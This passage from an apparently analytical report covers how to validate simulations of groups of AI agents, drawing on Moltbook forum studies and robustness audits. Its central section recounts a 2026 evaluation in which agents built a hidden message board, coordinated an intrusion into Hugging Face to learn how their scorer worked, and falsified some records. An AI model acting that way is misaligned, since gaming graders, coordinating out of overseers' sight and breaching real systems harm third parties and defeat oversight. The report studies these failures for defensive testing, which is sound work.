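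Field data give some support for the direction of the effect, since margins rose where two stations both used the software, as the simulation would predict. In the terms of Axtell and colleagues, this is at most relational equivalence, and the evidence comes mainly from one industry in one country. The simulation also produces the opposite result with a different learning rule, so "pricing algorithms raise prices" is too broad a conclusion to draw from either source.

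The size of the margin increase didn't carry over from the simulation to the petrol stations. If both simulated sellers move from the competitive price to 1.78, a common result, their margins rise by about 65 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the petrol stations. Calvano and colleagues didn't fit their demand curve to petrol, so there was little reason to expect the two figures to match.

The field data do not show what mechanism produced the high prices. A regulator needs to know the cause to bring prices down, even though high prices harm consumers whatever produces them, an argument quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024). Suppose the regulator stops the stations' programs from seeing each other's past prices. If the programs were punishing price cuts, margins should fall, as they did for the simulated sellers without memory. If the programs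 already ignored their rivals' prices, or a shared supplier set both prices, the ban would do little.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain the programs and test them in a close copy of the market. That could identify the mechanism, but only if the authority tested the two stations' programs together, with everything they had learned. In the original simulation, coordination almost disappeared when a trained seller was paired with a new partner, so an authority that tested one station's program against a substitute might find nothing wrong.

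## Deployed agent populations compared with test assumptions

Researchers can read what AI agents post on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for agents that opened in late January 2026, but they can't see when a person told an agent to post something. The economists who studied German petrol stations had a similar problem, because they could see the prices but not the programs that set them.

Moltbook is still worth studying because nobody designed it to test a theory. Its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to write something. Each agent's owner describes its personality in one file, and Moltbook supplies another that suggests topics.

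### Whether agents on Moltbook influence one another

Simulated groups of LLM agents have often shown conformity and shared norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looks for similar effects on a much larger scale. It compares Moltbook's roughly 2.6 million registered agents with 25 in the simulated town of the 2023 Generative Agents study, about 1,000 in Project Sid, and about 65,000 on Chirper.ai, a social network of preset agents.

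In a study of Moltbook, agents had little influence on one another. They hardly changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked with, and no account stayed influential for long. The paper appeared about three weeks after Moltbook opened, so it couldn't have detected slower changes.

Li and colleagues also measured how similar the posts were in meaning. After the first few days, the average of all posts barely changed from day to day, while individual posts still differed greatly. They conclude that the society stabilised quickly as a whole, but averaging alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose any two posts have a similarity of 0.1, whichever days they come from, and no agent influences another. The averages for two days would have a similarity of about 0.53 with 10 posts a day and 0.999 with 10,000, because the differences between individual posts cancel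 out. The continued variety of individual posts is therefore better evidence about influence than the stable average.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. Some of this is compatible with the other study, since agents could copy the style of one community while the forum as a whole stayed varied. But the two papers' findings directly conflict on whether agents respond to approval.

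Even if the agents on Moltbook do ignore one another, the purchasing firm's agents may not. Moltbook doesn't require agents to agree, whereas the naming game rewarded them for agreeing. Purchasing agents that have to agree on a supplier are closer to the agents in the naming game in this respect.

The comment network also looks unusual. For *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from the forum's first two weeks. When one agent commented on another's post, the other returned a comment only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human social networks. About 86 per cent of first contacts came through new posts with few votes, so agents seem mostly to have responded to whichever posts they happened to see.

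The 1 per cent figure is probably too low, because the collection includes only 11.6 per cent of all comments made in that period. If the collected threads were a random sample and each agent in a pair commented once on the other, a true rate of 9.4 per cent would appear as 1.09 per cent. The sample favoured popular posts, so this correction is rough. A few accounts that comment on everyone's posts would also lower the figure.

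Popularity on Moltbook looks more like popularity in human communities. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites two studies in which, as in those communities, a few posts and accounts received most of the attention. In a third, the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of the upvotes, which is more unequal than in human social systems. An evaluator who checked a simulated forum only against the distribution of votes could therefore miss a large error in how often agents reply to one another.

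### How much people steered the agents

Moltbook probably had human users in the loop, although Li and colleagues treat it as a society without them. Ning Li reports that the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook then claimed, an average of 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) notes that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people triggered many of the posts.

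People also influence agents that post on their own schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that an owner's configuration files largely determine what an agent believes, how it writes and which topics it discusses. An agent that never changes its mind on Moltbook may be following a fixed description of its personality. An agent that appears to respond to upvotes may have an owner who noticed a popular post and asked for more like it. Human steering could therefore produce either of the conflicting findings about approval.

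Ning Li tried to separate automatic from human-prompted posting by measuring how regular the gaps between an agent's posts were. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while three gaps of six minutes followed by one of 24 hours give 1.7. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell into the first group and 54.8 per cent into the second.

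This method probably misses many autonomous agents. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours but posts at random on half of those occasions scores about 0.71, too high to count as autonomous. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of them to score below the 0.5 cutoff. A security breach also took the forum offline for about 44 hours. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent that posted every four hours without fail, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after, scores about 1.5 and counts as human-influenced.

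Li uses that shutdown as the main check of the method because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also says that agents on automatic schedules resumed before human operators did. These two claims contradict each other, so the shutdown only weakly supports the method.

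The paper's best-known claim is that people were behind the topics that made headlines, such as a religion about crustaceans and posts hostile to humanity. None of six such topics began with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify only four of the six first posters from their posting times, and four posters picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51 per cent of the time. Li also shows that these topics became rarer after the restart, with posts hostile to humanity falling from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total. However, the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own file suggested to agents, also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent, so a decline doesn't prove that people had been prompting the posts.

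The evidence of coordinated spam is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on one day. These comments made up almost a third of those collected at that point. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. A simulation in which every agent acts for itself couldn't reproduce this pattern. For the purchasing firm, the equivalent would be a manager changing the instructions of 20 agents at once, or a supplier contacting the firm through dozens of accounts.

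A comparison with people would show which patterns are specific to AI agents, but some Moltbook studies don't include one. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which studies how accounts make claims about AI identity, calls the lack of a human baseline its most important gap. It also didn't verify that all the accounts were non-human.

### Agents that evaluators treated as isolated

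Moltbook was designed for agents to interact, but in July 2026, agents that should have had no contact with one another set up a message board during a test at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with help from Redwood Research, the AI evaluation organisation METR reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained access to production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

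The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't complete. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

Testing one agent at a time could not have shown this collaboration. Suppose one agent in 10,000 leaves a first message for others. A hundred one-agent tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such an agent, and no other agent would be there to reply. With 30,000 agents running in parallel on a shared service, the chance is about 95 per cent, and the other agents can reply.

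The group also did things that had no equivalent in a single agent's run. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. METR found that the group reached milestones a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run.

Almost all the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, yet they took on different roles. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The main coordinators all stopped running early on 12 July, along with many other agents, and the attack then lost momentum. A model that tracked only the number of attackers would leave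 out whether the coordinators were still running, just as the earlier model left out whether the head buyer was in error.

On the board, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them reported a breakthrough. Agents that had been working on something else apparently joined because they heard of the success. This also differs from the simple model of a false price, where each contact adds the same small risk.

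### What the test accidentally included

Most of the tasks discussed on the board were broken. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Removing the impossible tasks would have removed one of the main conditions that led to the collaboration, though an evaluator might reasonably do so because such tasks can't measure ability. Purchasing agents will also meet impossible tasks, such as an order for a part that nobody makes any more.

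Clearing the environment didn't reset the agents' behaviour either. When OpenAI replaced the shared service on 6 July after an outage, the messages on an earlier board were lost, but agents began communicating again within about a day of the restart. OpenAI traces this partly to training, in which some agents had used improvised message boards since May and were sometimes rewarded for the results. Deleting files couldn't remove this habit because, unlike the false belief in the AI Village, it was in the model itself.

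OpenAI argues that the test did not represent its products, because the company had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, its production instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of the original level. This is good evidence that the test would exaggerate how often a deployed agent starts such an attack.

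A hundredfold reduction is weaker evidence about a large group. If 5 per cent of agents originally showed the behaviour, such a reduction would still leave about 15 agents in a population of 30,000. In July, a single agent started the board that carried most of the messages. METR also found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on that board quickly joined the attack. Unless the follow-up experiments included messages from other agents, they can't show how well the production safeguards resist influence from those messages.

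Some details of the incident remain uncertain. METR's team had six days on site and about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, did much of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. At least 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case METR found was a small experiment. These problems affect METR's account of the agents' reasons more than its broad finding that hundreds of them worked together.

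### Where the simulation ends

Misconfigured evaluations by Anthropic, Google and Meta also let agents reach real organisations in 2026. The evaluators had assumed that the agents could act only inside the test. Like the assumptions about the number of agents and how customers behave, this one is part of the model and can be wrong.

A larger simulation has more connections that could reach a real system by mistake. If the purchasing firm connects its test to 20 tools and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of pointing to a real system, at least one will do so about 18 per cent of the time. A mock ordering site might work perfectly while the email tool sends messages to real suppliers. Their replies would then influence the agents, and the firm couldn't repeat the same run. If the agents believed everything was simulated, the firm would also struggle to interpret what they did to the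 real suppliers.

Evaluators need to check just as carefully whether test runs are isolated from one another. OpenAI's agents had separate computing environments but shared a service that the company hadn't intended as a means of communication. METR notes reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards. Agents in the purchasing firm could use a comment field in the order database the same way, so 100 runs that share one copy of the database may not be independent.

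### What incidents can tell an evaluator

One incident is enough to show that a simulation omits something important. After the July 2026 incident, an evaluator can't assume that agents with separate tasks will ignore one another if they share infrastructure. A model of independent agents couldn't produce the message board under any settings, so the evaluator has to add a channel between the agents.

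We can't estimate from this incident how often such attacks happen. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, and "tens of thousands" is consistent with very different rates. The 1,200 agents on the board would be 6 per cent of 20,000 agents but 1.3 per cent of 90,000. Even the exact number wouldn't help much with predicting future attacks, because the agents influenced one another, so the 700 that joined one attack are closer to a single event than to 700 independent ones. One observed event is statistically compatible with an average of about 0.03 to 5.6 events in the same number of comparable tests.

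People also have to notice a failure before it can become evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only after Hugging Face had announced it. An alert on 27 June had led OpenAI's staff to an earlier message board, but they advised that the test could continue. The later outage got more attention because the agents had made a shared service unavailable. A less disruptive group might have continued for longer.

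Suppose 1,000 firms use purchasing agents. In 10 of them, an error stops deliveries, and in 100, the agents settle on prices that are 2 per cent too high. If people notice and report 90 per cent of the stopped deliveries but only 5 per cent of the overpayments, the public record will contain nine stopped deliveries and five overpayments, so the rarer failure will look almost twice as common as the other.

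The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions that METR wants root cause investigations to answer, including whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause. Records of the incident can suggest answers, but testing them usually requires changing the circumstances and running the agents again.

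As a sensible precaution, OpenAI had shut down and locked away the research model behind most of the attack. METR therefore couldn't query it or rerun the test without the impossible tasks, with fewer agents or with no shared service. The records show that impossible tasks, many agents and a shared service were all present during the attack, but not how much each contributed.

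## How simulations are validated, and a procedure for safety use

An evaluator who still has access to the model can rerun the agents without the impossible tasks or the shared service, which METR couldn't do. But the result is only as reliable as the simulation, and most researchers who simulate groups of LLM agents have done little to validate theirs.

### How researchers check their simulations

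*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 papers in which interacting LLM agents stand in for people. To validate their simulations, some researchers asked humans or language models whether the behaviour looked right. Others compared it with well-known social patterns, an earlier model or human data, or checked that the simulation was consistent with itself. In 22 papers, the main evidence was entirely subjective, and 15 of those had no other evidence.

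Many of the papers that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed aimed for "believability". In a typical test, paid online workers read a text and guess whether a person or a model wrote it. Larooij and Törnberg point out that untrained people are bad at this, and that a researcher can make a good result more likely by not showing a real text alongside the simulated one. Some papers used a language model as the judge instead, which Larooij and Törnberg consider worse.

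Comparing numbers can reveal differences that a quick look would miss. One team's simulation reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, where an early like or dislike attracts more of the same, but its agents followed the crowd more than people do. Even a careful comparison can measure the wrong thing, though. Researchers usually simulate social media to find out how a platform's design affects its users, but then check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Unless the platform's algorithm responds to writing style, that check provides almost no evidence about the design's effects, which depend on when and how users react to one another.

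Larooij and Törnberg apply the standard of operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its purpose in the conditions where people will use it. They conclude that even the most rigorous of the 35 papers don't establish this. Most of the papers also rely on a single run.

The review left out systems built to complete tasks, so its counts don't describe how firms test purchasing agents. Much of its criticism concerns whether a simulated person behaves like the real one, which matters little to a firm testing its own agents. But its criticism of judging simulations by believability still applies. A transcript in which agents haggle and compare delivery dates like experienced buyers may convince managers without showing how far a false price would spread.

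### Checking agents and checking populations

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) write in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that early papers on LLM simulation often use evidence that individual agents work to support claims about the whole group. They also distinguish reproducing an outcome from explaining it. A slide rule, for example, can multiply numbers, but it doesn't explain how most people multiply. A simulation that reproduces the outcome through an unrelated mechanism may still be useful for prediction if its predictions can be checked against observations. For a new safeguard there are no observations yet, so the evaluator needs some reason to think the simulation works the way the real system does.

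*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes how flaws in individual agents become flaws in a simulated population. Interaction can amplify a small flaw. It can also make agents more alike, so that a population that starts with varied profiles drifts into an artificial consensus. An evaluator who checks variety only at the start can easily miss this drift.

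The simple model of a spreading false price shows that a population can be sensitive to small changes in how agents behave. Each agent had 10 contacts and a 0.2 chance per step of returning to the right price. If an erring agent passes the false price to each contact with probability 0.018, the reproduction number is 0.9 and errors die out. If the probability is 0.022, the reproduction number is 1.1 and errors can persist in a large, evenly mixed population. An evaluator who sent one agent 1,000 test messages would measure that probability with a standard error of about 0.004, which is as large as the gap between the two cases. The measurement would look excellent for a single agent but would not show whether errors die out or can persist in the population.

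A test can also match the population's behaviour and still mispredict the effect of a safeguard, because two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the deployed agents pass the price on with probability 0.05 and correct it with probability 0.2, while the agents in the test do both twice as often. In each case about 60 per cent of agents are in error, so the test seems accurate. If the firm added an automatic check that raised the correction probability by 0.4, the reproduction number in the deployment would fall from 2.5 to about 0.8 and the errors would die out. In the test it would fall only to 1.25, leaving about 20 per cent of agents in error, so the firm may reject a safeguard that would have worked.

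Taillandier and colleagues therefore want researchers to validate the environment, the individual decisions, the interactions and the overall outcome separately. They warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment lends credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has checked. The purchasing firm faces the reverse risk, that using its real agents could lend credibility to invented suppliers.

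They also grade the uses of LLM simulation by how well current methods can support them, rating role-playing games highly and precise numerical forecasts from unconstrained language models as unsupported. For exploratory work, they ask that the main patterns survive new random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of language model, and that evidence could in principle prove the simulation wrong. Requiring a change of language model makes sense for claims about people, since a fact about voters shouldn't depend on which company's model plays them. But a firm that will run only one model doesn't need its result to hold for others, at least until it switches.

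### Robustness audits

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* shows how much a small change of wording can matter. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. The researchers described every agent as a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, but they wrote the description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

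Agents running GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between formats was about as big for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about half as big for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For DeepSeek v3.2 it was about 1 point, so a researcher who had tested only that model would have concluded that format doesn't matter. How the code handles unreadable replies is worth checking in any similar test. Here, the program recorded a defection if an agent gave an unreadable reply twice, so a format that confused the agents would make them look selfish. The researchers logged unreadable replies, so confusion can be distinguished from a choice to defect.

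Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, made agents cooperate more. Presenting the game's history differently changed cooperation by less than 10 points in most cases.

The second experiment put 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation on a social network for 15 rounds. When the researchers made connected agents slightly more likely to share an opinion, the proportion of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46 to 54 per cent, turning a mostly mixed network into a mostly divided one. Doubling the number of posts each agent saw increased the division a little further. Changing how much agents remembered or how often they were active had no significant effect, though the researchers note that this doesn't prove the result is robust to either.

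They interpret the two kinds of sensitivity differently. A claim about echo chambers should depend on who is connected to whom, so that sensitivity only limits where the claim holds. But a claim about cooperation may be a product of the implementation if it depends on bullet points, which shouldn't matter.

Their proposed audit starts with a stated claim and a list of changes to try, each marked as relevant or irrelevant to the claim. Before seeing any results, the auditor chooses the changes, the models, the number of runs and the criteria for deciding whether the claim holds. The audit report then gives the size of each effect and classes the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. The researchers don't present their own experiments as full audits. Their results strongly support doing such audits, but don't yet show that the procedure detects false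 claims.

A firm testing AI agents needs to distinguish instead between the parts of the simulation it copied from the deployment and the parts it made up. The purchasing agent's instructions are part of the real system. If the agent behaves better when its instructions are in a table, the firm has learned which version to deploy, and has no reason to want the same result from both. But the simulated supplier's personality is made up, so there is no correct choice between writing it as a list and writing it as a paragraph. If rewording it changes whether a false price spreads, the firm can't base a launch decision on the test until it knows more about its suppliers.

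Rewording the agent's own instructions is still useful, as Reid and colleagues suggest in their 2025 report. It shows how much the group's behaviour might change the next time someone in the firm makes small edits to the prompt.

### Deciding what the simulation has to get right

Some simulations have no real system to match, but their builders can still say what would count as accurate. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which six AI companies compete on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. Language models made decisions for the companies, their funders and a regulator over 40 simulated months, while written rules determined the scores and the consumers' behaviour. They tested whether keeping benchmark questions private would narrow the gap between a company's scores and its users' satisfaction. The gap narrowed on ten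 of 13 benchmarks and widened on three.

Nobody can observe the same market twice, once with public benchmarks and once with private ones. Dave and colleagues therefore say they judge the simulation only on the direction of each effect and the order of the conditions, and make no claim about the size of any effect in real markets. They tested the robustness of the result by replacing the language models with simple rules, and the direction of the effect stayed the same on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. They also repeated the comparison with two other language models, but with only three runs per condition for each.

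The most informative check was a control. The simulation includes a private benchmark whose scores come out late and reward a slightly different mix of abilities. When the team kept the delay but restored the original mix, the consistent pattern disappeared, so the delay alone couldn't have caused it. The purchasing firm could run a similar control with a change that should have no effect, such as renaming the suppliers. If false prices then spread differently, something is wrong with the test.

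Dave and colleagues acknowledge limits to these checks. Both versions of the simulation use the same scoring rules, so their agreement doesn't test those rules. A formula based only on the starting conditions explained 97 per cent of the variation in the effect, but most of that variation came from differences between benchmarks that the team had fixed at the start. They therefore don't count the figure as evidence about what happened during the run. When they began with a different set of benchmarks, two of the three gaps that had widened no longer widened in the rule-based runs.

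Dave and colleagues also use pattern-oriented modelling, a method from Grimm and colleagues (2005) that involves matching several patterns at once. They add a distinction between patterns that the modeller built in and patterns that nobody programmed. Reproducing a built-in pattern shows little more than that the program works.

The purchasing firm's false prices could spread through agents' contacts or come from a permanently wrong file. Both models put 60 per cent of agents in error, so that figure alone can't distinguish them, but several patterns together could. Starting with a single erring agent, the contact model has one or two after the next step, while the file model has about 30. In the contact model, erring agents should also tend to be one another's contacts. A few days of real logs might be enough to rule out one of the models.

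### A procedure for the purchasing firm

These methods and those from the earlier experiments suggest a sequence of steps for testing a group of AI agents. Most of the steps have some published support. The order, the combination and the details for the purchasing firm are this report's synthesis, and it remains to be tested whether the whole sequence works better than a cheaper one.

| Step | Example for the purchasing firm | Support |
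|---|---|---|
| Name the behaviour and the decision | At least 20 of 100 agents act on the same false price within a day; choose between 4 and 10 contacts per agent | Published: the first step of the robustness audit |
| State the experimental frame | Ordinary demand, website outages of up to four hours, no attackers, one-day runs that start with a month of saved notes | Published: simulation theory (Zeigler and Sarjoughian) |
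| Set tolerances before seeing results | Failure rates within a factor of two; each safeguard changes the rate in the same direction | Published: the robustness audit, and Axtell and colleagues |
| Build the most detailed version the firm can afford | 100 real agents, a copy of the ordering software, recorded outages, simulated suppliers and managers | Published for models of people; synthesis for AI agents |
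| Remove one element at a time | Fewer agents, forms instead of free text, no managers | Published for the voter models; testing backups together is synthesis |
| Compare normal runs and interventions | Plant a false price, switch on the approval rule, clean the shared file | Published for a simulated epidemic (Dyer and colleagues); synthesis for AI agents |
| Test on held-out conditions | Seven contacts per agent, a supplier's bankruptcy | Published as a principle; the way of choosing conditions is synthesis |
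| Widen the deployment in stages | 5, 20, 50 and then 100 live agents | Published guidance from Reid and colleagues; the numbers and written predictions are synthesis |
| Revalidate after changes | A new model, tool or department | Published evidence that changes matter; the choice of what to rerun is synthesis |

The firm runs the detailed version early to see what it loses by simplifying. With 100 agents making 50 decisions each, a run takes 5,000 decisions. Cutting the group to 20 agents saves four-fifths of that. Replacing free text with forms saves very little, so the firm has no good reason to do it unless the deployed agents will use forms too. An evaluator should try the simplifications that save the most computation and keep the details that add little.

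Removing one element at a time can miss safeguards that back each other up, like the manager's approval and the automatic price check. Ten elements form 45 pairs, which is too many to test at full size. The firm could test only the pairs whose elements do similar jobs, and accept that it might overlook an unexpected pair.

Rare failures make any comparison difficult. If the failure occurs in 1 of 100 runs of the full version and 1 of 100 runs of the reduced one, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is roughly 0.1 to 10, so the firm can't claim that they agree within a factor of two. If it instead plants a false price at the start of each run, and the price spreads to 20 agents in 50 of 100 runs of each version, the interval narrows to about 0.8 to 1.3, which is well within a factor of two.

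To estimate the failure rate, the firm multiplies the share of planted errors that spread by the rate at which errors occur naturally. If false prices enter the system on 2 per cent of days, and half of them spread, the failure should occur on about 1 per cent of days. The firm can estimate the 2 per cent by testing single agents on thousands of real quotations, which takes little compute. The calculation works only if planted errors spread like natural ones. A price that an evaluator invents may be less plausible than one an agent has misread from a real document, so the firm should plant errors that its agents have made.

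Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberate disturbance for rare failures, rather than repeating ordinary runs and waiting for one to occur. They suggest withholding information from some agents, giving agents contradictory goals, interrupting their tools, or adding a malfunctioning agent. Replaying the same day with and without a safeguard also keeps chance differences between days from deciding the comparison. Dave and colleagues paired their runs this way but couldn't control the randomness in the language model itself, so some noise remained.

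The evaluator also has to find failures in thousands of pages of logs. A language model can do most of the reading, but Reid and colleagues advise comparing its verdicts with those of human readers on a sample. Suppose ten of 1,000 runs contain a failure, and the model catches nine of them but also flags 2 per cent of the clean runs. It will flag about 29 runs in total, and fewer than a third of those will contain a failure. A firm that reported the raw count would give a failure rate of about 2.9 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent.

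Someone outside the development team should choose the held-out conditions, and the team should see the results only once, so that nobody can adjust the reduced model until it passes. The same person could run the attacks. Reid and colleagues want attackers to be independent of developers or to have incentives to find real problems, because developers have deadlines to meet.

Held-out conditions from the detailed simulation still test only whether the reduced model matches that simulation. To find out whether either one matches reality, the firm has to deploy something. Reid and colleagues describe four stages: simplified scenarios, a realistic but isolated test, a limited pilot with extra oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the firm should find out why before going further.

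A pilot with five agents has the same problem of scale as a simulation with five, so the firm should expand it gradually. Before each increase, it could write down what the simulation predicts. Twenty working days without the failure would be weak evidence that it is rare, since a failure with a daily chance of almost 14 per cent would still be absent for that long 5 per cent of the time. But those days would also produce thousands of messages and orders, which the firm could use to check how long agents keep an outdated price, how quickly a correction travels and how often managers reject an order. If the simulation gets these common patterns wrong, the firm has little reason to trust its estimate of a rare failure.

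Some of this work should be repeated after every update. The Prisoner's Dilemma results suggest that a new model, or even a reformatted prompt, can change the group's behaviour completely or not at all, and that nobody can tell which without a new run. A sensible compromise is to keep a small set of runs with planted errors, repeat them after every change, and repeat the full procedure if the results move outside the tolerance. Adding agents or departments requires the full procedure regardless, because the old runs don't contain the new connections.

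### Runs without failures

Suppose the firm runs the full simulation 300 times and the failure never appears. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The firm can therefore give 1 per cent as an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For other numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound as the exact calculation.

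If each run represents a working day, a failure rate at this bound of 1 per cent would still give the firm about a 92 per cent chance of at least one failure in a year of 250 days. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure and 15 million agent decisions.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the firm made its 300 runs by replaying ten recorded days 30 times each, and the failure depends mostly on what kind of day it is, it effectively has only ten observations. The upper bound on the share of dangerous days is then about 26 per cent. Even with 300 independent runs, if the evaluator's software detects only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles from 1 to 2 per cent.

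Even with perfect detection and independent runs, the bound accounts only for sampling error. It applies to the failure rate in the simulation, which may differ from the rate in deployment. For example, if a failure occurs only during an outage and the mock supplier website never goes down, no number of simulated runs would reveal it.

Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor to allow for the difference between simulation and deployment. The evaluator multiplies the simulated failure rate by this factor, which should be smaller for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and larger for a complex setting. With a simulated rate of 2 per cent and a factor of 3, the firm would plan for a failure rate of 6 per cent.

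A firm that sees no failures should apply the factor to the upper bound on the failure rate, because multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero. After 300 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 per cent, and a factor of 3 raises it to about 3 per cent. This figure combines a statistical limit with a judgement, so it is not a 95 per cent bound on the real failure rate.

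Only earlier comparisons between simulated and real failure rates can justify the factor. In OpenAI's simulations of ChatGPT conversations, a factor of 5 would have covered most of the prediction errors, but not the one for calculator hacking, which was about 21 times as common as predicted. Those comparisons involved single agents in a mature product, so they give the purchasing firm only a rough starting point. The firm's own pilot could supply better figures, at least for failures common enough to measure.

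A safety factor also doesn't help the firm choose between designs. If the simulation gives a failure rate of 2 per cent with 4 contacts per agent and 1 per cent with 10, the second design still has the lower rate after both are multiplied by 3. In the real deployment, the first design might fail less often if the supplier websites often go down, as in the earlier example.

### What a failure or a clean result is worth

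A failure deserves investigation even in a small, crude test, but the absence of one is usually much weaker evidence. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its planned deployment can suffer a cascade of false prices. If it can, the five-agent test has a 30 per cent chance of showing one, because the test lacks so many of the necessary conditions. If it can't, the test still has a 5 per cent chance of showing one because of some flaw in the simulation. Seeing a cascade would raise the firm's estimate from 50 to 86 per cent, while seeing none would lower it only to 42 per cent.

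The positive result still doesn't prove that the deployment will fail. The voter model without a social network showed sudden switches that the detailed model didn't, and a test without managers can show errors that a manager would have stopped. The firm should remove the test's conditions one at a time to find which ones the failure depends on, then check whether the deployment will have them. If a shared file and one misread quotation, both of which the deployment will include, are enough to cause the cascade, the firm has a problem whatever else the test left out. If the cascade happens only when all five agents read every message, it may be an artefact of the small group.

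This asymmetry depends on the kind of test, so better testing can change it. Suppose the firm replaces the five-agent test with a full-sized simulation containing many planted errors and outages. If the deployment is vulnerable, this test has a 95 per cent chance of showing a cascade. Because the test is harsher than reality, it also has a 30 per cent chance of showing one if the deployment is safe. A cascade would raise the estimate only to 76 per cent, while a clean result would lower it to about 7 per cent.

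The firm can't easily know whether the test would catch 95 per cent of such failures, but it can get some idea by deliberately making the system unsafe and checking whether the test detects the problem. It could switch off the price checks, instruct one agent to repeat a false price to everyone, or recreate a failure that another company has reported. If the test misses a danger the firm has planted, a clean result is weak evidence that the system is free of dangers the firm doesn't know about.
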